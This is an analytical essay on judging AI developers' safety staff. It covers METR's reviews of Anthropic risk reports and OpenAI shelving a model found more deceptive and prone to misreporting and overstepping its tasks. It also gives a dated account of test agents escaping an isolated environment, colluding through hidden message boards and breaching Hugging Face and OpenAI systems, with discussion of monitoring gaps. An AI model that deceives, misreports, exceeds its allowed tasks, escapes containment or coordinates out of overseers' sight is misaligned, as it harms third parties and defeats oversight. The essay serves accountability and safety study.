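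Questions about particular events work better than questions about attitudes, such as "Do you feel able to raise concerns?", which staff can easily answer with a polite yes. An assessor who asks "When did you last think a test was inadequate, and whom did you tell?" can then look for the message in which the concern was raised.

### Grading the findings and checking the repairs

METR grades its objections to a risk report by their effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning it, and a critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion.

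An assessor judging the staff also needs to record who was responsible for any failure. A missing test might be critical, but the evaluators are not at fault if managers refused them the computing time and they reported the refusal. Each finding should state what the duty required, what happened, why, and who could have prevented it.

The company should then name a person and a date for each repair. After that date, the assessor tests the control again, because somebody can mark a task as closed without fixing anything. For example, if evaluators had tested an outdated version of a model, the assessor would compare the version numbers of the tested and released models at the next two releases. A repeated fault is worse than a new one because the staff already knew about it.

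### Which evidence to trust most

The table ranks the main types of evidence from strongest to weakest. A company that expects an assessment could stage any of them.

| Evidence | Why it counts | How a company could stage it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that changed after a safety finding | The change usually costs time or money | Announce a launch date it never expected to meet, then blame safety for the delay | Read the engineering schedule from before the finding |
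| A report by staff of their own company's breach | It exposes the company to criticism or penalties | Confess to trivial breaches, or to a serious one that was about to become public | Compare the dates of discovery and disclosure, and look for worse breaches |
| Disagreement recorded before a decision | The objector risks annoying a superior | Ask somebody to write a mild objection that everyone expects to fail | Look for a specific objection and a reasoned reply |
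| Test logs and notes made before a decision | The writer did not yet know how the decision would turn out | Backdate them, or run a test that the model is sure to pass | Compare system timestamps and rerun the test |
| Accounts given after a decision | They can explain gaps in the record | Agree on a story beforehand | Interview people separately and compare their accounts with the records |
| Policies, organisation charts and training counts | They show what the company meant to do | Copy a policy, or make everyone click through a course | Ask for a case in which the policy changed what somebody did |

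Records made before a decision are better evidence than later accounts, mainly because hindsight can distort memory. Even without lying, an evaluator who approved a model that later caused harm has a strong motive to remember having doubts, and one whose model proved harmless will tend to remember a thorough test.

The order is only a starting point, because a detailed test log can be worth more than a vague objection. A single piece of evidence can also be both favourable and unfavourable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters it uses to block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The disclosure is evidence of candour, but the delay in noticing the gap is evidence of weak checking.

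A lack of recorded disagreement is as ambiguous as a lack of internal reports. Staff may have objected by telephone because the company's lawyers had warned them about what they put in writing. The assessor can compare early drafts with final reports, since a warning that appears in a draft but not in the final report is a recorded disagreement, even if nobody called it one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

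METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the closest public example of outsiders checking internal safety staff's work. METR was judging the reports' arguments, so an assessor has to infer the staff's performance from METR's findings.

In its October 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of sabotage, meaning acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and a critique by the company's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, but could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used to train its models. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

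One of those revisions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers check this reasoning for signs of bad intent, but a model penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed the report. The staff deserve credit for correcting an answer that had favoured their case, but they should have checked it before giving it to a reviewer.

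In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections. The model might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do.

The evidence on that limit came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but Anthropic questioned those five again and then counted them all as saying no. In March, METR believed that all five had changed their answers, but by May it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic said it had counted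 this person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other faults in the survey. The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent gave the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey was described to respondents as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and its key table was labelled as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

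Anthropic made a mistake by following up only on the alarming survey answers, even if those conversations were fair. Some of the eleven employees who said no may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them again, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable. Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding the problem, since it had published the original answers in its system card, the document describing the model's tests. The mistake was a failure of competence, and it was serious because Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on this survey.

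METR agreed with Anthropic's report in May that the risk from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence the report did not contain. METR had run its own evaluations, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. An assessor has to judge whether the conclusion was right separately from whether the evidence available at the time supported it. Months of safe use after a release are evidence about the model, but staff who had to advise before the release could not have known about them.

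Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and revised it, resolving two significant issues and six minor ones. METR noted in its review of the revised version that both major objections remained. It also expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. In private correspondence, Anthropic admitted that experiments on the model's ability to carry out covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

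METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 risk report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. A review based only on a report can expose weak reasoning, but it could hardly have caught the mistaken answer about training or the miscounted survey response, because METR learned of those only by asking for information that was not in the reports.

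For the November review, METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's staff missed a warning meant to give the company time to prepare, though competent people could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

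Together, the reviews are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's staff correct errors when outsiders find them and write arguments specific enough to criticise. They are also evidence that the staff sometimes rely on facts they have not checked properly. They provide little evidence about whether the staff would oppose an executive over a launch, because the Opus models were already in public use when METR reviewed them.

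### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, in a rare public example of a safety finding stopping a launch. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original news report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

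OpenAI's decision to shelve a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, is strong evidence that safety findings can stop a release there. It cancelled the launch the day before its developer conference. An assessor would still want to see the safety staff's dated recommendation and find out whether any executive had argued for launching. The news accounts do not name the person who recommended shelving the model or the person who made the decision.

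The case was also easier than many that safety staff will face. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so there were commercial as well as safety reasons not to launch. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for security incidents, and its chief executive had called earlier that month for slower AI development, which would have made a launch more awkward. A model that customers would love but that could help someone build a weapon would be a much harder test of the staff's influence.

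One stopped release does not show that staff stop every release they should. Even inadequate staff have a fair chance of stopping one, as in the earlier example of ten difficult decisions.

The best check is to compare GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, with the models it released. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This does not mean the release was a mistake, but an assessor should find out which standard GPT-6 Astra met and GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and whether OpenAI set that standard before it saw the results.

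David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned at about the same time. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him agreeing with other departing staff that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He was well placed to know, but this is a general judgement given afterwards. An assessor should ask him which launches he had in mind and then look for the records of those launches.

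### Grading an invented release file

Suppose a developer launches a model on 12 June. Its framework requires staff to test the version that customers will receive, and sets a limit of 60 per cent on a biological weapons test. The safety committee must see all the results before it approves release, and engineers must switch on any safeguard the committee demands. The assessor grades each item as strong, fair or weak evidence that the staff did their job, and marks any breach of duty as a failure.

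| Date | Item in the file | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Test plan with the 60 per cent limit | Strong | Evaluators fixed the limit before they knew the score |
| 20 May | Certificates showing that all 11 evaluators completed a safety course | Weak | They prove attendance |
| 28 May | Version 7 scores 41 per cent, with raw logs | Strong, for version 7 only | The assessor reran part of the test and got a similar score |
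| 2 June | Engineers finish training version 8, and nobody tests it for biological risks before the launch | Failure, critical | The framework requires a test of the version that customers receive |
| 4 June | An evaluator asks for two days of computing time to test version 8, and the product lead refuses | Strong | She noticed the gap and tried to close it before the launch |
| 5 June | She reports the refusal to the head of evaluations, who replies "Noted" | Strong for her, failure for him | He could have told the committee and did not |
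| 9 June | The committee's minutes say "biology tests passed" and make a cyber filter a condition of release | Fair | The committee demanded a safeguard, but nobody asked which version the tests covered |
| 12 June | System log shows the cyber filter running an hour before the launch | Strong | An automatic record confirms that engineers met the condition |
| 30 June | Memo from the head of evaluations says version 8 had changed too little to need a new test | Weak | He wrote it after the launch, and nothing from before it supports him |
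| 14 July | Version 8 scores 44 per cent | No weight in judging the staff | The score is reassuring about the model, but nobody had it when the committee decided |

The evaluator did her job. She found the problem, asked for what she needed and told her superior in writing when she did not get it. If the company had given her a way to contact the committee directly, she should arguably have done that too.

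The head of evaluations did not carry out his oversight duty. He may have believed that version 8 hardly differed from version 7, and the July score suggests he was right about the risk. But the framework did not let him make that choice alone, and the committee approved the release without knowing he had made it. He deserves a poor grade, but whether he also deserves blame depends on why he kept quiet. The assessor should therefore interview him privately, and the product lead separately. The product lead was not on the safety staff, but the refusal belongs in the findings because it helped cause the failure.

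The design was also at fault, because the committee's papers did not have to state which version each result came from. Even an attentive member could have missed the gap. The company could fix this by putting a version number beside every result and having the deployment system block any version that has no result. The assessor should return after the next two launches and compare the version numbers in the committee's papers with those in the deployment log.

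## What does an incident prove about the staff who were meant to prevent it?

In the invented release file, a reassuring score that arrived after the launch was irrelevant to judging the staff, because nobody had it when they made the decision. A disaster after the launch should be treated the same way. Outsiders seldom look closely at safety staff until something has gone wrong, and by then the harm seems to prove that somebody failed.

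An incident is some evidence of failure. Under the earlier invented figures, adequate staff had a 90 per cent chance of a year without a reported incident, and inadequate staff had a 70 per cent chance. A year with an incident therefore has a probability of 0.1 if the staff are adequate and 0.3 if they are not. An outsider who began 80 per cent confident in the staff should now believe that they are adequate with probability:

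(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.08 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 57 per cent

The incident moves the outsider much further than a quiet year did, but the staff are still more likely to be adequate than not.

American criminal law makes a similar allowance. Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines when they fine a company, and under the Guidelines an effective compliance programme can reduce the fine. Failing to prevent or detect the offence "does not necessarily mean that the program is not generally effective". If failure alone ruled out the reduction, no company could receive it, because every company being sentenced has failed to prevent an offence. The company's conduct afterwards counts separately, and it can still lose the reduction if it learns of the offence and unreasonably delays telling the authorities.

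### How hindsight distorts the judgement

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement of a precaution. One group read evidence as if at an administrative hearing, before any flood, and decided whether a city should take a precaution to protect a riverside property owner against flooding. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

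In the first group, who looked ahead, 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution. In the second, who looked back after the flood, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Most of the second group therefore condemned a choice that about three-quarters of the first would have made. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group received instructions meant to counter the bias, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the second.

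The third group's result matters most to an assessor. The case involved a flood rather than a software test, and specialists may resist hindsight bias better than these participants did, but an assessor who promises to allow for the bias is probably still affected by it. It is safer not to tell whoever judges the staff's conduct what the outcome was.

The assessor can build a dated file in which each entry contains only what one person had seen by that day, then show some entries to experts who don't know what happened, mixed with alerts from the same weeks that proved harmless. The harmless alerts should be chosen at random, because someone who knows the outcome will tend to pick dull ones that make the real warning stand out. If nine out of ten experts would have stopped the test, the person who let it run probably fell below a competent standard. If four would have, the person made a choice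 on which competent people disagree, even if it turned out badly.

It is difficult to keep experts from recognising a famous incident. The assessor may have to disguise the details or recruit experts from a neighbouring field, and some will still recognise the case.

### From the harm to the person

An incident is evidence against a particular member of staff only if several other things are true. The table lists the questions to ask, in order, and what follows if the answer is "no".

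| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Could a competent person have foreseen the risk at that date? | The staff are not to blame for missing it, unless their job was to search for new risks and they did not search |
| Was a particular person responsible for it? | The failure belongs to the executives and directors who assign duties |
| Did red flags reach that person? | Look at the reporting system, and at whoever had the information and kept it |
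| Did the person respond competently? | The person did not discharge the duty |
| Would a competent response have changed the outcome? | Any failure still counts, but the harm does not show how serious it was |
| Did the company disclose and correct the problem promptly? | This is a second failure, possibly by different people |

Under the US Department of Justice's guidance on compliance programmes, prosecutors should ask a version of the third question, namely whether the company had earlier opportunities to detect the misconduct and why it missed them.

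### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing these questions. The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The "shared service" is an internal system that supplied software to the test environments.

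| Date | What happened | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on the shared service, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to the run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
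| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought back a rebuilt service and resumed cyber evaluations | Leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered | OpenAI told the service's supplier about the flaw |
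| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | They stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
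| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach | | |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack | | |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were, but on three dates before the breach, somebody at OpenAI saw agents doing something the test environment was meant to prevent, or saw traces of it.

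### What could staff have foreseen?

Hardly anyone would have predicted this exact incident in April. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident".

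But staff did not have to predict exactly how the incident would unfold. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is a useful precedent from negligence law. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp in, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

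The equivalent here is the risk that agents would leave their test environment by some route and interfere with systems outside it. OpenAI had long known that models cheat when cheating earns a reward, and wrote in its report that it had studied the problem extensively. The ExploitGym paper had also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and a model that rarely gives up has a reason to look for another way when it can't solve a task. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

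The risk became easier to foresee over time. Before May it was a general worry, but after 26 May it had happened at least once, in training. By 5 July responders had found an administrator-level compromise of a system that the test relied on. Anyone who knew both facts when the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July had ample reason to expect another attempt, but the public record does not show whether anyone knew both.

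### Whose job was it?

The on-call responders may have been computer security staff with no responsibility for how models behave, although they are the obvious people to blame because OpenAI's report describes their advice. OpenAI observed that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

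OpenAI's planned changes suggest that responsibility was unclear. The company promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, which behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides on matters such as pausing a run or letting it resume. It would hardly need to write these rules if it already had usable ones.

An assessor should investigate the promised rules but not treat them as an admission of fault. American federal courts do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. A developer can also tighten a rule that was already reasonable. But an assessor can use the promised rules to decide which older documents to request, starting with the on-call instructions in force on 27 June.

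Monitoring raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's systems for reading the agents' written reasoning covered nearly all internal coding work but much less of the research runs such as these. Reviewers can't be faulted for overlooking transcripts they were never sent. The people who decided where to monitor have more to explain, and would need to show how they compared the risks of the two kinds of work.

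### The responses of 27 June and 7 July

Of the three warnings, the one on 27 June shows a human decision most clearly. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to its source. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

That advice might have been competent. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so some alarming activity is normal, and a responder who stopped every run that raised an alert would make the test impossible. The responders may have believed that the agents were still confined. To judge them, an assessor would need to know whether they had heard about the events of May, what their instructions required, how many similar alerts they had handled that week, and whether they could stop the run themselves. OpenAI says only that they "advised", so somebody else may have made the decision.

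The failure to escalate is harder to defend. On 27 June responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know that the board existed. This could have happened in at least three ways. The responders might have told nobody, they might have recorded the board in a ticket that a manager never read, or a manager might have read about it and judged it too trivial to pass on. Each explanation puts the fault on a different person, and OpenAI's report does not reveal which is true.

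OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Staff who receive an urgent alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff in this incident would have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. It would be unfair to mark them down for breaking a rule that did not yet exist. An assessor can still ask why a company testing models for their ability to attack computers had no such rule.

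The decision to resume on 7 July may have mattered more, although it has attracted less attention. Responders had just found that something had taken control of the shared service, and they spent about a day and a half fixing the flaws they found. The repairs did not address the agents' habit of looking for such flaws, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a weakness that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart or describe the conditions for it. A competent approver would have asked what had taken control of the service, why, and what would stop it from doing so again.

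### Would a better response have prevented the breach?

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough. If OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted in early July, the agents could still have escaped through the one it didn't know about, as they did. The stop would have prevented the breach only if it had led somebody to discover the message board's significance and keep the tests off until the environment was much stronger. Intervening in May might have done more, because OpenAI found that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board and the internet access were available.

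Better monitoring would have given staff more time. METR dated the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July and found that more than 50 agents had joined within hours. The attack began on 11 July, so anyone reading the transcripts would have had over two days' notice. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

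That claim should be discounted slightly because OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the incident looked like, and METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's claims were correct. More importantly, an alert does not stop a run by itself, and staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

### How quickly did OpenAI find and disclose it?

An assessor should measure the time from an event to its detection separately from the time between detection and disclosure. OpenAI was slow to detect its role in the Hugging Face breach but quick to disclose it. Its agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, and it connected them to the attack nine days later, on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone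 to the police without knowing who was responsible.

Legal deadlines tend to limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, both counted from when the provider becomes aware. A developer whose staff never look for incidents can therefore meet every deadline.

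A separate incident makes OpenAI's record on disclosure look worse. From May, agents apparently belonging to OpenAI posted messages on a little-used German wiki. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August by searching the open web. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public on 4 September and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such cases.

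The wiki posts caused no obvious harm and do not clearly fit the European code's categories, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report them under it. They matter more as a possible warning. Nightingale's report, described by Fortune (2026), found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. That evidence is circumstantial, but the date of the visits is worth establishing because, if employees saw the wiki before 7 July, OpenAI had a fourth warning before it resumed the tests.

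### What remains unknown about the staff

METR's investigation provides independent evidence about the agents but very little about the staff. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. METR disclosed these limits and said it had weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, but it stood by its conclusions.

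According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that a full investigation of such an incident should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would work. Investigators could answer all these questions without learning why the on-call staff let the run continue.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's oversight of these tests was plainly insufficient. Somebody probably fell short of a competent standard between 27 June and 7 July, because a confirmed warning did not reach the people who needed it. But nobody outside OpenAI can say who, and no public evidence shows that any staff member knowingly neglected a duty. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models in training and testing. That review would be the natural place to look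 for the missing names, tickets and instructions.

After the breach, the staff also had a duty to decide whether the model had become too dangerous to keep developing. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause. OpenAI stopped training the main model four days after its public disclosure. An assessor would want to see whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended stopping, when it did so, and which threshold it applied.

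### A weakness that developers share

In July and August 2026, Anthropic disclosed details of the tests in which its models hacked three companies. The disclosures showed that, as at OpenAI, monitoring was weakest on models that testers had deliberately left less restrained.

The fact that two leading developers had the same gap counts partly in favor of the staff at both companies. An evaluator who accepted it was behaving normally for the profession. But comparing evaluators with their peers cannot reveal a weakness they share, like this one.

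Not knowing about a risk stops being an excuse once incidents have made it public. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, every developer knew that agents in a cyber evaluation could break out of the test environment and attack an uninvolved third party. Even if nothing went wrong, staff who ran a similar test the following month with no working monitor would be much more clearly at fault than staff who had done so before the disclosure.

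### What a departing employee can establish

Former employees can fill some gaps in the documents. They may know that a review took ten minutes, that everyone understood a deadline couldn't be moved, or that a warning went to someone who never answers messages. But in public they often give a general verdict, which is harder to check than details like these.

David Robinson's October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", is a recent example. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued that OpenAI relies too heavily on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. In passages quoted by People Matters, he wrote that AI developers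 should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and planning that one human error does not lead to disaster.

Robinson's criticism fits the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the test within days. But it isn't independent confirmation, because he cited OpenAI's runaway agents as an example. An assessor who counted both the incident and his opinion of it would count some of the same evidence twice.

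His account of why he left may be more useful. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. If the pace stops a senior safety employee from pressing an objection, the company's escalation routes do not work well, regardless of its policies.

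OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI did stop training the model behind the breach and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so its claim about pausing is true, though limited.

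But the first of those examples doesn't rebut Robinson's complaint that OpenAI acts after problems emerge, because OpenAI stopped that model only after it had attacked another company. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample, since internal tests revealed the problem before customers had the model, though it is only one case and an unusually easy one.

### Selection and motive

People who resign and publish an essay are not a random sample of the staff. Contented employees rarely publish their views, and unhappy ones may keep quiet because they own shares, fear for their careers or have seen colleagues lose their jobs. OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

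Invented numbers show how little a single critic may prove. Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff. If oversight is good, each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving and criticising it publicly in a given year. If oversight is poor, the chance is 3 per cent. The probability of at least one public critic is then:

- 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent if oversight is good;
- 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent if it is poor.

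A large company will therefore probably have a public critic whether its oversight is good or poor. The number of critics is much more informative. Six or more would appear in about 56 per cent of years with poor oversight, but in fewer than 2 per cent of years with good oversight. Robinson described himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues", which is stronger evidence of poor oversight than his resignation alone. However, the calculation treats each departure as independent. Colleagues talk to one another and read one another's essays, so six departures over one dispute may be little stronger as evidence than a single departure.

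Motive can distort testimony in either direction. A former employee might exaggerate to justify leaving or to attract attention, while one who still holds shares might soften the story. Robinson wrote the safety reports for the launches he now thinks were too careless, so he is partly criticising his own work. That makes his criticism a little more credible, although resigning also lets him distance himself from the reports. None of this shows he is insincere, and OpenAI has at least as much reason to present its staff's work favourably.

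Motive matters less when a claim is easy to check. If a former responder said that a manager had messaged her on 27 June telling her to leave the run alone, an assessor could look for the message and ask the manager. Whether the message existed would matter more than her reputation or any grudge she held.

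## Who has failed when safety staff are overruled, bypassed or dismissed?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

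If that report is accurate, some of the blame for the breach moves from the on-call responders to people well above them. An assessor who looked only at the safety staff's results would miss this, because oversight that management overruled can look the same from outside as oversight nobody carried out.

### Four ways for oversight to fail

When a known kind of risk gets past the safety staff, one of four things has usually happened, and different people answer for each.

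| What happened | Who answers first | Who else may have to answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff missed the risk | The staff member, if a competent person would have seen it | A manager who hired someone unqualified or gave one person three people's work | The results that the person had at the time |
| Staff saw the risk and stayed silent | The staff member | Managers who had punished earlier reports, and a board that gave staff no way around those managers | Drafts, notes and messages to colleagues from before the decision |
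| Staff reported the risk and management overruled them | Whoever overruled them | The board, if it knew or had no means of finding out | The warning, the reply and the reasons for it |
| Management denied staff the information or authority to act | Whoever withheld it | The board, for not checking, and any staff member who told nobody about the obstacle | Requests for data, computing time or powers, and the answers |

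Bypassing the safety staff, for instance by launching a model without telling them, belongs in the last row.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when staff stay silent. If ten people saw a risk and only one kept quiet, that person should probably explain why, but if all ten kept quiet, the managers should explain why nobody spoke up.

Management has not necessarily failed when it overrules a warning, because safety staff are sometimes wrong and most frameworks leave the final decision to executives. The assessor should ask whether the executive had the authority to decide, understood the warning and answered it. The reply that the two OpenAI employees reportedly received was a poor answer to their warning. A launch date is a reason to want a test finished quickly, but it has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough.

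On this account, the executives who replied bear more responsibility than the employees who warned them. But it is unclear from the report who the executives were, or whether oversight was part of the two employees' jobs. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and reporters went looking for this one after the breach, which it seemed to have predicted. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

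The board's share of the blame depends on what information reached it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in September when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. If the committee knew about the emails and did nothing, it failed too. If executives kept the emails from the committee, that was a second failure on their part. The directors would still have to explain why nothing required executives to pass on such a warning, which was roughly the complaint against Blue Bell's board in *Marchand*.

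### Did the company give the safety lead the means to do the job?

The National Society of Compliance Professionals (NSCP), a membership body for compliance staff in American finance, has written questions to distinguish a compliance officer's failure from the firm's. NSCP supports the New York City Bar's factors for deciding whether to charge compliance officers, but considers them only a partial solution because they concentrate on the officer. Its *Firm and CCO Liability Framework* (2023) therefore includes four questions about management as well as five about the officer. A "yes" to any of them counts against holding the officer liable. The right-hand column of this table adapts the questions to the head of safety at an AI developer.

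| NSCP's question, shortened | What to check for an AI safety lead |
|---|---|
| Did management fail to give the officer actual responsibility, ability or authority over the conduct? | Whether the lead could delay the release or only comment on it |
| Did management fail to give enough support, such as resources? | The staff, time and computing power that the lead requested and received |
| Did management have the opportunity to review the relevant policies? | Whether executives saw the test plan and its thresholds |
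| Did management fail to respond properly once it knew of the problem? | The reply to the lead's warning, and what changed afterwards |
| Did the officer escalate the problem? | A specific warning to somebody who could stop the release |
| Did the officer consult lawyers or compliance consultants and act on their advice? | Advice from lawyers or outside evaluators, and whether the lead followed it |
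| Did the officer reasonably rely on other people or the firm's systems? | Whether the lead had any reason to doubt what the training team supplied |
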